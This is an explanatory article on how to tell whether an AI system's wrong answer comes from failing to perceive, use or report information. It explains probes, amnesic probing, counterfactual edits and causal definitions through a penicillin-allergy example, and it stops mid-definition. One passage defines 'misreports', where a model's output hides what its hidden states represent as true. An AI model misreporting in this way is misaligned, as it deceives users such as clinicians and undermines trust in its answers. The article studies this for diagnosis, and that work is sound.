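# Attributing a wrong AI answer to a failure of perception, reliance or reporting

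## What are perception, reliance and reporting failures?

Error attribution is the attempt to find out why an AI system gave a wrong answer. A wrong answer is most puzzling when the input contained the information the system needed. The system's model may have failed to register the information (a perception failure), registered it without using it (a reliance failure), or reached the right answer but given a different one (a reporting failure).

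An invented case shows the difference. A doctor asks an AI assistant which antibiotic to give a patient with a bladder infection. The patient's record is several pages long, and one line on the first page lists a penicillin allergy. Laboratory results show that both amoxicillin and nitrofurantoin would work against the bacteria. The assistant recommends amoxicillin, but the allergy rules it out because amoxicillin is a penicillin. A worked example in *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical reasoning, makes the same point. Nitrofurantoin would have been a sound choice.

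Real models make this kind of mistake. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on 1,547 prescribing questions drawn from hospital records. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient whose record listed a heparin allergy. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, 85.4% of the allergy errors went away. This fix is simple and useful, but it doesn't show what caused the errors. A second copy of the list, close to the question, might help a model that had failed to register the allergy, but it might equally help one that had registered it and ignored it.

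The cause matters because each failure needs a different fix. If the allergy never registered, the hospital should change the model's input, for example by providing a cleaner scan or a shorter record, or find a model that handles long documents better. If the allergy registered but had no effect, a cleaner scan will not help. The developer has to make the answer depend on the allergy, through training or by separately checking every drug against the allergy list. If the model settled on nitrofurantoin but wrote "amoxicillin", the error occurred in the last step, and changing the answer format may be enough.

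Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, showed how much the success of a fix can depend on the cause of the error. They sorted wrong answers to factual questions into those where the model lacked the fact and those where it reliably produced the fact under a neutral prompt. Adding an instruction to be entirely factual corrected 9% to 51% of the errors that models made despite knowing the fact, depending on the model and the setting, but at most 3.2% of the errors that came from ignorance.

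### How a model gets from a record to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3, for example, has 96. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the description of this process that many later researchers use. Each layer reads from a running sum, the residual stream, computes something and adds its result back. After layer L, the stream at one token position holds

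h(L) = e + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(L)

where e is the token's embedding and u(i) is what layer i added. This list of numbers, at one layer and one token position, is a hidden state. In the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

The residual stream does no processing of its own, and Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in it unless a later layer deletes it. So a fact can remain in the hidden states for most of the computation without any later layer using it, which makes reliance failures possible.

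Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between token positions. When the model processes the doctor's question at the end of the prompt, attention can bring in what earlier layers stored at the word "penicillin" on page one. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input. The model uses the hidden state at that position to pick the next token.

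To do so, it converts that hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities,

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. Drawing a token at random with these probabilities is called sampling; always taking the top score is greedy decoding. Suppose that nitrofurantoin has a score of 3 and amoxicillin a score of 2, that each name is a single token, and that no other token is in contention. At a temperature of 1, the software will still draw amoxicillin about 27% of the time. The chosen token joins the input, and the model runs again to produce the next one. A single wrong answer can therefore be an unlucky draw from a model that would usually have got it right.

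A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so the doctor could give it a photograph of a paper record. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the standard design, in which an image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into an embedding. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that a projector then converts the encoder's output into the form the language model uses for tokens, and the resulting image tokens join the text tokens in a single sequence. These steps can lose detail. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder of Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and then averages them down to 256 tokens. Each token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which would be about three lines high if a page of fifty lines filled the image.

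### What would have to be true inside the model

The three failures resemble the categories of cognitive error that accident investigators apply to people, but their definitions concern the inside of a model.

In a perception failure, the input contained the needed information, but the model formed no usable internal representation of it. A text model always has an embedding for the word "penicillin", but it also needs a hidden state that ties penicillin to this patient as an allergy rather than, say, as a drug the patient took last year. If no hidden state at any layer makes that connection, perception has failed.

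In a reliance failure, the model represented the information, but its answer did not depend on it as it should have. For example, some hidden state encodes the allergy, but deleting the allergy from the record would not change the recommendation. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, produced such errors with edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs. The model Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the original pictures, and for 131 of those it gave the same count after the picture was edited. They then used a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from hidden states. Among the answers that followed the familiar count, the probe favoured the true count at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases, and those look like reliance failures. In the rest, the model may have failed to represent the extra leg, or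 it may have represented the leg in a form that the probe could not read.

In a reporting failure, the model reaches the right answer internally but outputs a different one. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered YES every time it had to judge whether a conclusion was valid, and so scored exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.) The model's YES logit also generally exceeded its NO logit by more when the conclusion was valid, but YES was higher every time, so a constant bias toward YES hid a largely correct ranking.

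Some reporting failures are slips, which show no sign of intent. For example, the model works out that nitrofurantoin is right but names the wrong option letter. Others are misreports, in which the output contradicts or hides what the model represents as true. It would be a misreport if the assistant told the doctor that the record listed no allergies while its hidden states represented the allergy as real.

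### Causes outside the three

Several other explanations can account for the amoxicillin answer, and some are easy to check. One is that the allergy may never have reached the model. Software often shortens long records or has another model summarise them first. Chen and colleagues did both. They used GPT-5-Chat to extract each patient's allergies from the clinical notes, and when a prompt was too long for a model, their software dropped the oldest events of the hospital stay but kept the allergies. An investigator needs the exact prompt the model received, since the hospital's copy of the record may differ from it.

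The model may also have lacked background knowledge, in this case that amoxicillin is a penicillin. This is a common cause in some settings. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four vision-language models factual questions about pictured plants and animals. In 50.7% to 63.8% of the examples, the model recognised the species but answered wrongly, and answered wrongly again when the question named the species.

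A model can also reason badly from information it did use. The assistant might have taken the allergy into account and concluded that a short course would be safe. This kind of error can be hard to distinguish from a reliance failure. GPT-5.4 recommended intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys clear, for a patient with a high creatinine level, a sign of poor kidney function. Chen and colleagues class this as a reasoning error. But unless someone changes the creatinine value and checks whether the answer changes, the value could just as well have played no part.

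Finally, the grader (the rule, person or model that decides whether an output counts as right) may be at fault. For example, a specialist may have already ruled out the patient's allergy, but nobody updated the record the grader used. Grading rules can also distort research results. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretability without actionability* that a probe could separate hazardous from harmless patient cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written replies caught only 45.1% of the hazards. A reply counted as a catch if it contained words from fixed lists of urgent terms. Sound advice that used none of those terms would have counted as a miss, so part of the gap may come from the grader.

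### From many errors to one

Much of the evidence on these failures concerns large sets of errors. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten vision-language models pictures such as a blue banana, which the models sometimes called yellow. In most of the models, the hidden states encoded the odd colour about as strongly when the answer was wrong as when it was right. The researchers concluded that the models see well but fail to act on what they see. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), by contrast, attributes 53% of 8,573 failed attempts at a test of intuitive visual reasoning to perception, 41% to inferences about things the picture does not show, and 5% to reasoning. Both findings could be right, since the tasks and the methods of sorting errors differ.

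Neither finding is enough to identify the cause of a particular error. Even if a hospital had established that nine in ten of its assistant's errors were reliance failures, the amoxicillin error could be an exception. That would be more likely if this record was a blurred scan and the others were typed. Averages also hide exceptions. In LLaVA-v1.5, one of the ten models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested, the internal trace of the odd colour was about 16% weaker in the 33 failures than in the successes.

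Per-sample attribution, or assigning a cause to one particular error, requires tests on that error. An investigator can change the input and check whether the answer changes, or use activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the matching state from another. The investigator usually ends up with an operational label, which is a cause assigned from the outcome of a defined test without a claim that it is the true cause.

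In *AuDiR*, Wei, Ma and Chen (2026) tested Gemini-3.8-flash on 201 questions about sound recordings under three conditions: with the recording alone, with a rule needed for the answer added, and with a written description of the relevant sounds added as well. Accuracy was 29.3%, 31.3% and 98.5%, respectively. They labelled an item "failed perception" if the model first got it right under the last condition, and "capable" if it got it right from the recording alone. The test is repeatable, but Wei and colleagues say that it identifies no unique internal cause. Guessing would produce about 25% correct answers from the recording alone, so most of the "capable" labels could be lucky guesses.

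*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, sensibly codes a case only as specifically as the evidence allows when several causes would produce the same transcript. For the amoxicillin error, a coder might record that the allergy did not affect the answer and leave open whether perception or reliance failed.

### Other names for the same distinctions

Researchers have no common vocabulary for these failures, and similar words can refer to different measurements. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in the early steps of arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. The models may not have used what they represented, although "saying" in the title suggests a reporting failure. Okcu, Wang and colleagues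 (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a model moving through a small text maze. They distinguish wrong beliefs about the maze, wrong preferences among outcomes, and a failure to turn beliefs and preferences into the right move. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose it.

| Terms | Used by | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
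| Perceptual blindness, arbitration failure | Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Perception failure, reliance failure |
| Availability, influence | Zhou and colleagues | Availability without influence is a reliance failure |
| Knowing, acting | Basu and colleagues | Knowing without acting may be a reliance or a reporting failure |
| Knowing, saying | Goel and colleagues | Knowing without saying may be a reliance or a reporting failure |
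| Ignorance, error | Simhi and colleagues | Ignorance is missing background knowledge; error despite knowledge resembles a reliance or reporting failure, but concerns facts from training |
| Belief, preference, action | Okcu and colleagues | A wrong belief may be a perception failure; a wrong preference falls outside the three; a failure to turn belief into action is closest to a reliance failure |

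### Where the three-way split strains

Perception comes in degrees. Before the maze model began to reason, probes on its hidden states identified its exact cell 34.8% of the time, but came within one step of it 95.5% of the time. Whether the model had perceived its position depends on how precisely it needed to know that position to choose its next move. Similarly, an assistant's hidden states might encode that the patient has a drug allergy but not which one. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that their labels have this problem, because a model can pass their recognition test while representing the object too coarsely to answer the question. Simhi and colleagues excluded intermediate cases by counting a fact as known only if the model gave it in all six attempts, and as unknown only if it gave it in none.

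The stages also overlap in time. Vo and colleagues cite two earlier studies which found that vision-language models sometimes recognise a pictured person or place only after the layers that would have recalled facts about it. The model forms a representation, but not where the rest of the computation can use it, so one could fairly call this a failure of perception or of reliance. The stages blur further in models that write out their reasoning, because each token becomes input for the next. A model can make an error in an early line and then reason faithfully from it.

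An error can also have more than one cause. Suppose a model scores amoxicillin 2 points above nitrofurantoin when the patient has no allergy, and an allergy would cut that lead by 3 points if the model fully registered it and fully used what it registered. If the model registers the allergy at 80% strength and uses what it registered at 80% strength, the lead falls by 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.92 points, and amoxicillin stays just ahead. With only one of these weaknesses, the lead would have fallen by 2.4 points, and nitrofurantoin would have scored higher. Repairing either perception or reliance would have prevented this error, so neither failure is more its cause than the other.

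## Was the information represented inside the model?

A perception failure and a reliance failure can produce the same wrong answer, so an investigator has to look inside the model to tell them apart. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that can only weight and add up the numbers in a hidden state. If a probe can detect the penicillin allergy in the hidden states of the run that recommended amoxicillin, a perception failure becomes less likely, though how much less depends on how the investigator built the probe and what else it might be detecting.

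### How to build a linear probe

The investigator starts with labelled inputs, for example 600 patient records, half of which list a penicillin allergy. They run every record through the model and save the hidden state at one layer and one token position, often the last. They then fit a logistic regression, which turns each hidden state into a probability that the record lists the allergy:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

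Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of the numbers times their weights, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over the training records, where y is 1 for a record with the allergy and 0 for a record without it. The language model itself doesn't change. If w·h + b comes to 2 for a new record, the probe gives an 88% probability of an allergy.

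A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a probe has enough weights to fit a few hundred training records perfectly even if their labels are random. Only its score on held-out records is evidence that the model represented the information. Choosing the layer also requires separate data. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) split 600 trials into three equal parts. They fitted a probe at every layer on the first part, chose the layer that did best on the second, and reported accuracy on the third.

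Investigators should take the same care with a single error. Suppose an investigator tries a probe at each of 32 layers on the amoxicillin run, and each probe has a 5% chance of falsely indicating that the model represented the allergy. If the probes erred independently, the chance of at least one false signal would be 81% (1 − 0.95³²). Neighbouring layers tend to err together, so the actual chance would be lower, but the investigator should still choose the layer before examining the failed run.

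Probes are also limited by their labels, which describe what the records contained. Nobody has labels for what the model represented. If a probe is correct on 95% of held-out records, the errors on the other 5% may arise because the model represented those records wrongly or because the probe decoded the model's representation wrongly.

In a single case, a high probe reading means that the hidden state contains something that was correlated with allergies in the training records. If the comparison records never mention penicillin, the probe may have learned to detect the word rather than the allergy. The investigator should include comparison records that list penicillin as a past prescription, or as an allergy of the patient's mother.

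### What else could produce a high score?

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this task only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as

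selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

This control suits properties of single words. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, notes that it is less clear how to apply the control to whole sentences, and an allergy is a property of a whole record. One option is to shuffle the labels between inputs, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) does for small models trained on formal tasks such as parity (whether a count is odd or even). The control probes for parity stayed at about 50% accuracy, while the real ones reached at least 99.97%. Shuffling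 guards against memorisation and against leaks between training and test data. It can't reveal a probe that detects the word "penicillin" instead of the allergy, because shuffled labels no longer match either.

A classifier that uses only the text, not the model's hidden states, can help with that problem. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes one based on weighted counts of words and word pairs. It detected jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules) with an AUROC of 0.981 and toxic text with an AUROC of 0.903. A probe with the same scores on the same data would not be evidence that the model represented anything beyond vocabulary.

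Comparing probes with word counts is a more demanding test when the wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict, from hidden states, what kinds of capability a request calls for. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were right on 94.0% of ordinary requests, against 83.3% for a word-count classifier. On 220 requests whose wording pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 60.5% for the probes and 38.6% for the classifier. The probes evidently relied partly on wording, but they also picked up information that the word counts missed.

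Even an untrained network can pass a probing test. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can accurately read a broad class of input properties from a network with random weights, if the network is wide enough. In their simulation, a linear probe recovered two coordinates almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. Such a network preserves information about its input, but no training has organised that information for use. Probing an untrained copy of the model therefore gives a useful baseline.

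### Decodable information may go unused

If the probe passes all these checks, the allergy is decodable, meaning a classifier can read it from the hidden states. But as Belinkov points out, the researcher trains the probe separately from the model, so the probe's success can't show that the model uses that information in its own predictions.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting information and checking whether the model got worse. For a property with two values, they fit a probe with weights w and remove that direction from every hidden state:

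h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

They then fit a new probe to what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common class.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing the most common class. Deleting this information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words almost unchanged, at 94.2% compared with 94.0% before. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information, which a probe could read with 89.5% accuracy, cut word prediction from 94.1% to 12.3%. Part of this drop came from the amount deleted, since removing the same number of random directions cut accuracy to 56.5%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deletion. Six is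 a small number, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a model can carry readable information that a later step doesn't depend on. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, note that deleting information through repeated removal makes random changes to a model's hidden states, and they demonstrate two more targeted methods. Deletion can also remove too little. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, adds that if performance doesn't change, the model may have had another copy of the information or another route.

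If a sound probe detects the allergy in the amoxicillin run, that is evidence against a perception failure. It doesn't establish a reliance failure, because the model might have used the allergy and then reasoned badly about it.

### When a probe finds nothing

Low probe accuracy doesn't show that a property is absent from the model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists drawing that conclusion among the inappropriate uses of probing. Elazar and colleagues made too strong a claim when they wrote that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information.

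For example, suppose a model uses two numbers, each either 1 or −1, to encode whether a patient has the allergy. The numbers match if the patient has it and differ if not. If all four combinations are equally common, logistic regression on the two numbers learns weights of zero and gives every record a probability of 50%. But the product of the numbers is 1 for every patient with the allergy and −1 for every patient without it, and a later layer of the model could compute something equivalent.

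The probe may also be in the wrong place. The model could store the allergy at the word "penicillin" on page one and never copy it to the last position. A probe at the last position would miss it, although attention could still retrieve it from page one. A probe trained on too few records can also miss information that the model represents.

A negative result is more convincing if the same probe works on similar records of the same length and format, and if probes at other positions and more flexible probes also fail. In one experiment in *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe reached 56.0% and a probe with a hidden layer reached 52.5%, so the low score was probably not due to using a linear probe. For the amoxicillin run, a low score would support a perception failure only after checks like these, and even then it would not prove one.

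### Facts in long inputs

*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea that a model can find a fact and still answer wrongly. The paper tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a Gemma model on two kinds of task. In one, the prompt held 100 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to give the second member of a named pair. In the other, the model had to answer a question from 30 documents, only one of which held the answer. A probe at the last token predicted the position of the right pair or document.

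For the identifier pairs, the probe at the best layer found the position almost perfectly, even when the model gave a wrong value or replied that the pair did not exist. In the document task, the best probe was also right more often than the model. Lu and colleagues called this pattern "know but don't tell". Items in the middle of the input took more layers to locate, and the model answered correctly less often when the probe's accuracy peaked at a later layer.

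The name overstates what the experiment established. The probe identified the answer's location, but the model had to produce the answer itself, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these are different abilities. In the doctor's case, a hidden state could mark a line on page one as relevant without encoding which drug it names. The document results also compare two averages. If a probe is right on 80 of 100 prompts and the model on 60, the probe could still be wrong on half of the model's 40 errors.

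Ravulapalli and colleagues went further by requiring their probe to identify the answer itself and scoring it only on the model's errors. Each prompt contained eight nouns paired with eight action words, plus 64 random tokens as a distraction. The model had to give the action word paired with one of the nouns. Across the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, the probe identified the right word in about 32% of the errors on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight words at random. The highest figure was 65%, for OPT-1.3B.

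They also kept the pairs fixed and changed only the noun in the question. The probe's output followed the new noun about half the time on average. A probe that only detected the words in the prompt could not have done this. The effect was larger in an easier version with four pairs and no distraction, where the probe identified the right word in 47% to 80% of the errors made by eight other models, compared with 25% by chance.

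The hidden states therefore retained the right answer in some of the errors. But for the median model in the main experiment, the probe was right on only 29% of those errors, and some of its correct readings must have been luck. If each error is either fully readable or leaves the probe guessing at random among the eight words, then about 19% of the errors were readable (0.19 + 0.81 × 0.125 ≈ 0.29), and roughly a third of the probe's correct readings were lucky guesses. Ravulapalli and colleagues say that their measurement can't show that the model held the answer on any particular trial.

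### Does attention to the right place show perception?

Attention weights offer a different kind of evidence without requiring a probe. At each layer, these weights control how much each earlier token contributes. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined them in vision-language models, using pictures in which people had drawn boxes around the evidence for the answer. In the deeper layers, image tokens inside the boxes received more attention than tokens outside them, even when the model answered wrongly. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it.

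Attention weights alone don't show whether the information was represented. An attention weight controls how much information moves from a token, regardless of what the token contains. If the image encoder has blurred the line "allergy: penicillin", the model can attend strongly to the right patch of the photographed record and still get no drug name from it. Low attention doesn't show that the information was missing either, because the allergy could reach the last position through tokens in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites earlier work in which attention weights correlated only weakly with causal importance. The comparison is also an average over many wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether attention went elsewhere in a particular error.

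Liu and colleagues also darkened the parts of the image that received little attention and asked the question again. The share of exactly correct answers rose in all eight models they tested, by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points. This improvement fits a perception failure as well as a reliance failure, because removing clutter may help a model read text it had failed to read before.

The link to each model's own attention is weaker for the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models. Extracting their attention took too much memory, so the researchers used attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B for all four. The largest gain, from 38.5% to 49.6%, was in one of the LLaVA-NeXT models, where a different model had located the evidence. The researchers also added an instruction to use only words from the picture, which could by itself produce more exact matches when the answer is text in the image. In a separate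 test, instructing models to focus on the relevant evidence changed accuracy by less than one point, but that instruction was worded differently.

Liu and colleagues suggest that probes could complement attention. A probe on the attended tokens could test whether they encode the drug name, particularly if it is trained on pairs of images that differ only in that name.

### Four hundred patient cases

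The most striking claim about unused information comes from a medical study by Basu and colleagues. They tested whether models could spot patients who needed prompt action, and whether researchers could use the models' internal representations to correct the misses. One physician wrote half of the 400 cases as vignettes, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled each case as a hazard or as benign, and 144 were hazards.

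The main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged 65 of the hazards in its written replies, a sensitivity of 45.1%. It also raised false alarms on 40 of 256 benign cases. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states over all the tokens of each case and trained a logistic regression probe on them at each of the 28 layers. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982. They subtracted the sensitivity from the AUROC and reported the difference, 53 percentage points, as the gap between the model's knowledge and its behavior.

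The researchers tried four ways to close this gap. The first used a second model, Steerling-8B, which has a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. The second trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into more interpretable features, and turned up the 20 features most associated with hazards. The other two steered the model by adding a direction that pointed from the average hidden state of the missed hazards to that of the detected ones. They call one of these two methods activation patching, although it did not copy a hidden state from another run.

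| Method and setting | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts turned off (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 (20.0%) | 25 of 47 (53.2%) |
| Autoencoder features turned up | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| "Activation patching" at layer 22, highest strength | 16 of 79 (20.3%) | 5 of 65 (7.7%) |
| Steering at layer 23, highest strength | 19 of 79 (24.1%) | 4 of 65 (6.2%) |

The concept results look like noise. Turning off hazard concepts should make a model miss more hazards, but it corrected some misses, and turning off random concepts corrected even more (26 of 85) while losing 29 of the 47 detections. At a low strength, steering at layer 23 corrected five misses and lost five detections, about the same as a random direction. Only strong steering did clearly better, and the researchers had no random comparison at the highest strength. They tested the steering directions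 on the same 144 hazards they used to compute them, which probably makes the result look better than it is. The comparison also leaves out the benign cases, so steering that simply made the model raise more alarms would score well.

### How large was the gap?

The 53-point figure is the difference between AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, and sensitivity, which is the share of hazards caught at one particular cut-off. Accuracy puts the probe and the replies on the same scale. The probe classified 96.25% of the cases correctly and the replies were right on 70.25% (65 hazards and 216 benign cases), a gap of 26 points. This comparison still favours the probe, which learned from physicians' labels for these same cases, while the model had only a short instruction.

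The mixture of sources is a more serious problem. Hazards made up 132 of the 200 written vignettes but only 12 of the 200 real messages. A probe could therefore do well by detecting who wrote the text. Take a random hazard and a random benign case. The chance that the hazard is a written vignette and the benign case a real message is

(132/144) × (188/256) = 0.673

and a probe that detected only the source would rank all of these pairs correctly. In another 30.5% of pairs, both cases come from the same source. These are ties, which count as half:

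AUROC = 0.673 + 0.305/2 ≈ 0.83

A probe that only distinguished written vignettes from real messages, using no medical information, could still score well. If it classified every vignette as a hazard and every real message as benign, it would be right on 320 of the 400 cases (80%), a higher accuracy than that of the model's own replies.

Basu and colleagues do not report an AUROC within either source, but their overall AUROC of 0.982 implies a minimum for each. It means that the probe misranked about 1.8% of all pairs. Pairs of written vignettes make up 24.3% of the total. Even if every misranked pair were among them, the AUROC within the vignettes would be about 0.92, so the probe must have detected more than the source. Pairs of real messages make up only 6.1% of the total, so the minimum for them is only about 0.70.

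Vocabulary could explain much of the probe's remaining success. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.964 at the first of the 28 layers, before most of the model's processing. Averaging hidden states over all tokens at such an early layer gives something close to a tally of the words in the text. One physician wrote all the vignettes and perhaps used certain words mainly in the hazardous ones. A classifier trained on the text alone would have tested this explanation, but Basu and colleagues don't report one.

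The 45.1% sensitivity also understates how well the model replied. The parser (the grading software) accepted "contact your provider", but the model often addressed the care coordinator and wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved parser in the appendix raised sensitivity to 72.9%, or 105 of the 144 hazards, so the model had already flagged about 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed. A looser parser can also count more false alarms. With Steerling-8B, the improved parser found 11 more hazards and 7 more false alarms.

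The parser's faults may have biased the estimates of the correction methods, although Basu and colleagues argue that they didn't, because the same parser graded the replies with and without steering. The steering directions came from the difference between "detected" and "missed" hazards, and for about half of the misses that difference was in the wording of the reply. Some of the 19 corrections may only have changed "the patient's provider" to "your provider".

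A smaller gap probably remains, because the improved parser still left 39 misses. The probe made only 15 errors in all 400 cases, so it must have classified at least 24 of those 39 hazards correctly. These are the study's best candidates for reliance failures, though the probe may have recognised some by their source or vocabulary. The 12 hazards in real messages would be the most informative cases, because a probe relying on source would have misclassified them. The original parser counted three of them as detected by the model, but Basu and colleagues do not report how many the probe detected.

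## Did the answer depend on the information?

A probe can't show whether the recommendation depended on the allergy. To find out, an investigator changes that detail in the record, keeps everything else the same, runs the model again and compares the two answers. The changed record is called a counterfactual input. The test needs no access to hidden states, so anyone who can edit and resubmit the prompt can run it.

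### Three edits to the patient's record

The simplest edit is to delete the line that lists the allergy. The investigator then checks whether the answer changes, not whether it improves, because amoxicillin is a sound choice for a patient without the allergy. If the model recommends amoxicillin again, the allergy made no difference to which drug it named.

That result fits a reliance failure, but it fits a perception failure equally well, because removing the allergy line makes no difference to a model that never registered the allergy. The test compares an input with an output, and either failure stops the input from affecting the output. A reporting failure could also produce the result, if the model's internal choice changed from nitrofurantoin to amoxicillin when the line was removed but it wrote "amoxicillin" both times.

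Information can also affect the scores without changing the answer. In the earlier example with two partial weaknesses, the allergy cut amoxicillin's lead over nitrofurantoin from 2 points to 0.08. Deleting the allergy line would restore the 2-point lead, but amoxicillin would score higher either way. If the software reveals the scores, the investigator should compare them as well as the answers.

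If deleting the line changes the answer, the line had some influence, but the model may have misread it. For example, it may have treated penicillin as a drug that had worked for this patient before, and so leaned toward amoxicillin.

Replacing a detail can test a more specific explanation. Suppose the investigator changes "penicillin" to "amoxicillin" in the allergy line on page one, and the model switches to nitrofurantoin. The model can evidently register an allergy there and act on it, so it probably failed to connect amoxicillin with penicillin. This suggests missing background knowledge, although an exact match between the drug names may also make the line easier for the model to find through attention.

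The third edit moves the allergy line next to the doctor's question. If the model then recommends nitrofurantoin, it can probably connect the two drugs and act on the allergy, so missing knowledge is an unlikely cause. But this edit, like the repeated allergy list that Chen and colleagues tried, can't distinguish a perception failure from a reliance failure. If the model still recommends amoxicillin, the distance between the allergy and the question wasn't the only problem, and the investigator should consider missing knowledge or bad reasoning.

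### Would the error have happened anyway?

These edits show what the answer depended on. To find the cause of the error, the investigator has to ask whether it would have happened without a particular fault, such as the position of the allergy on page one. Lawyers use this "but for" test to decide whether one event caused another. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls causation between particular events "actual causality", as distinct from the general causation in claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer".

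The test fails when there is a backup cause. In a standard example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though the bottle would have shattered without her throw.

Halpern's definition handles this by freezing some facts as they actually were. An event X is an actual cause of an outcome if:

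1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other facts (possibly none) such that, if X had been different while those facts stayed as they were, the outcome would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock still hits the bottle without it, whichever facts we hold fixed.

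Medical records can contain backup causes too. Suppose the patient's record mentions an old amoxicillin prescription, and the hospital's guideline lists amoxicillin first. If either is enough to lead the model to amoxicillin, deleting only one won't change the answer, and an investigator who deletes one item at a time will conclude that neither mattered. If the two act independently, they are jointly the cause under Halpern's definition, and each is part of that cause.

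The definition doesn't settle which events to consider. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already argued that describing what depends on what isn't enough, and added assumptions about what normally happens. The assistant would also not have made the amoxicillin error if the laboratory had found the bacteria resistant to amoxicillin, but nobody would blame the laboratory for an accurate result. Neglecting the allergy is a better candidate for the cause because a competent assistant would normally have taken the allergy into account.

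When investigators can't observe what would have happened, they can try to estimate it. Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity as

PN = P(no error without X | X and the error both occurred)

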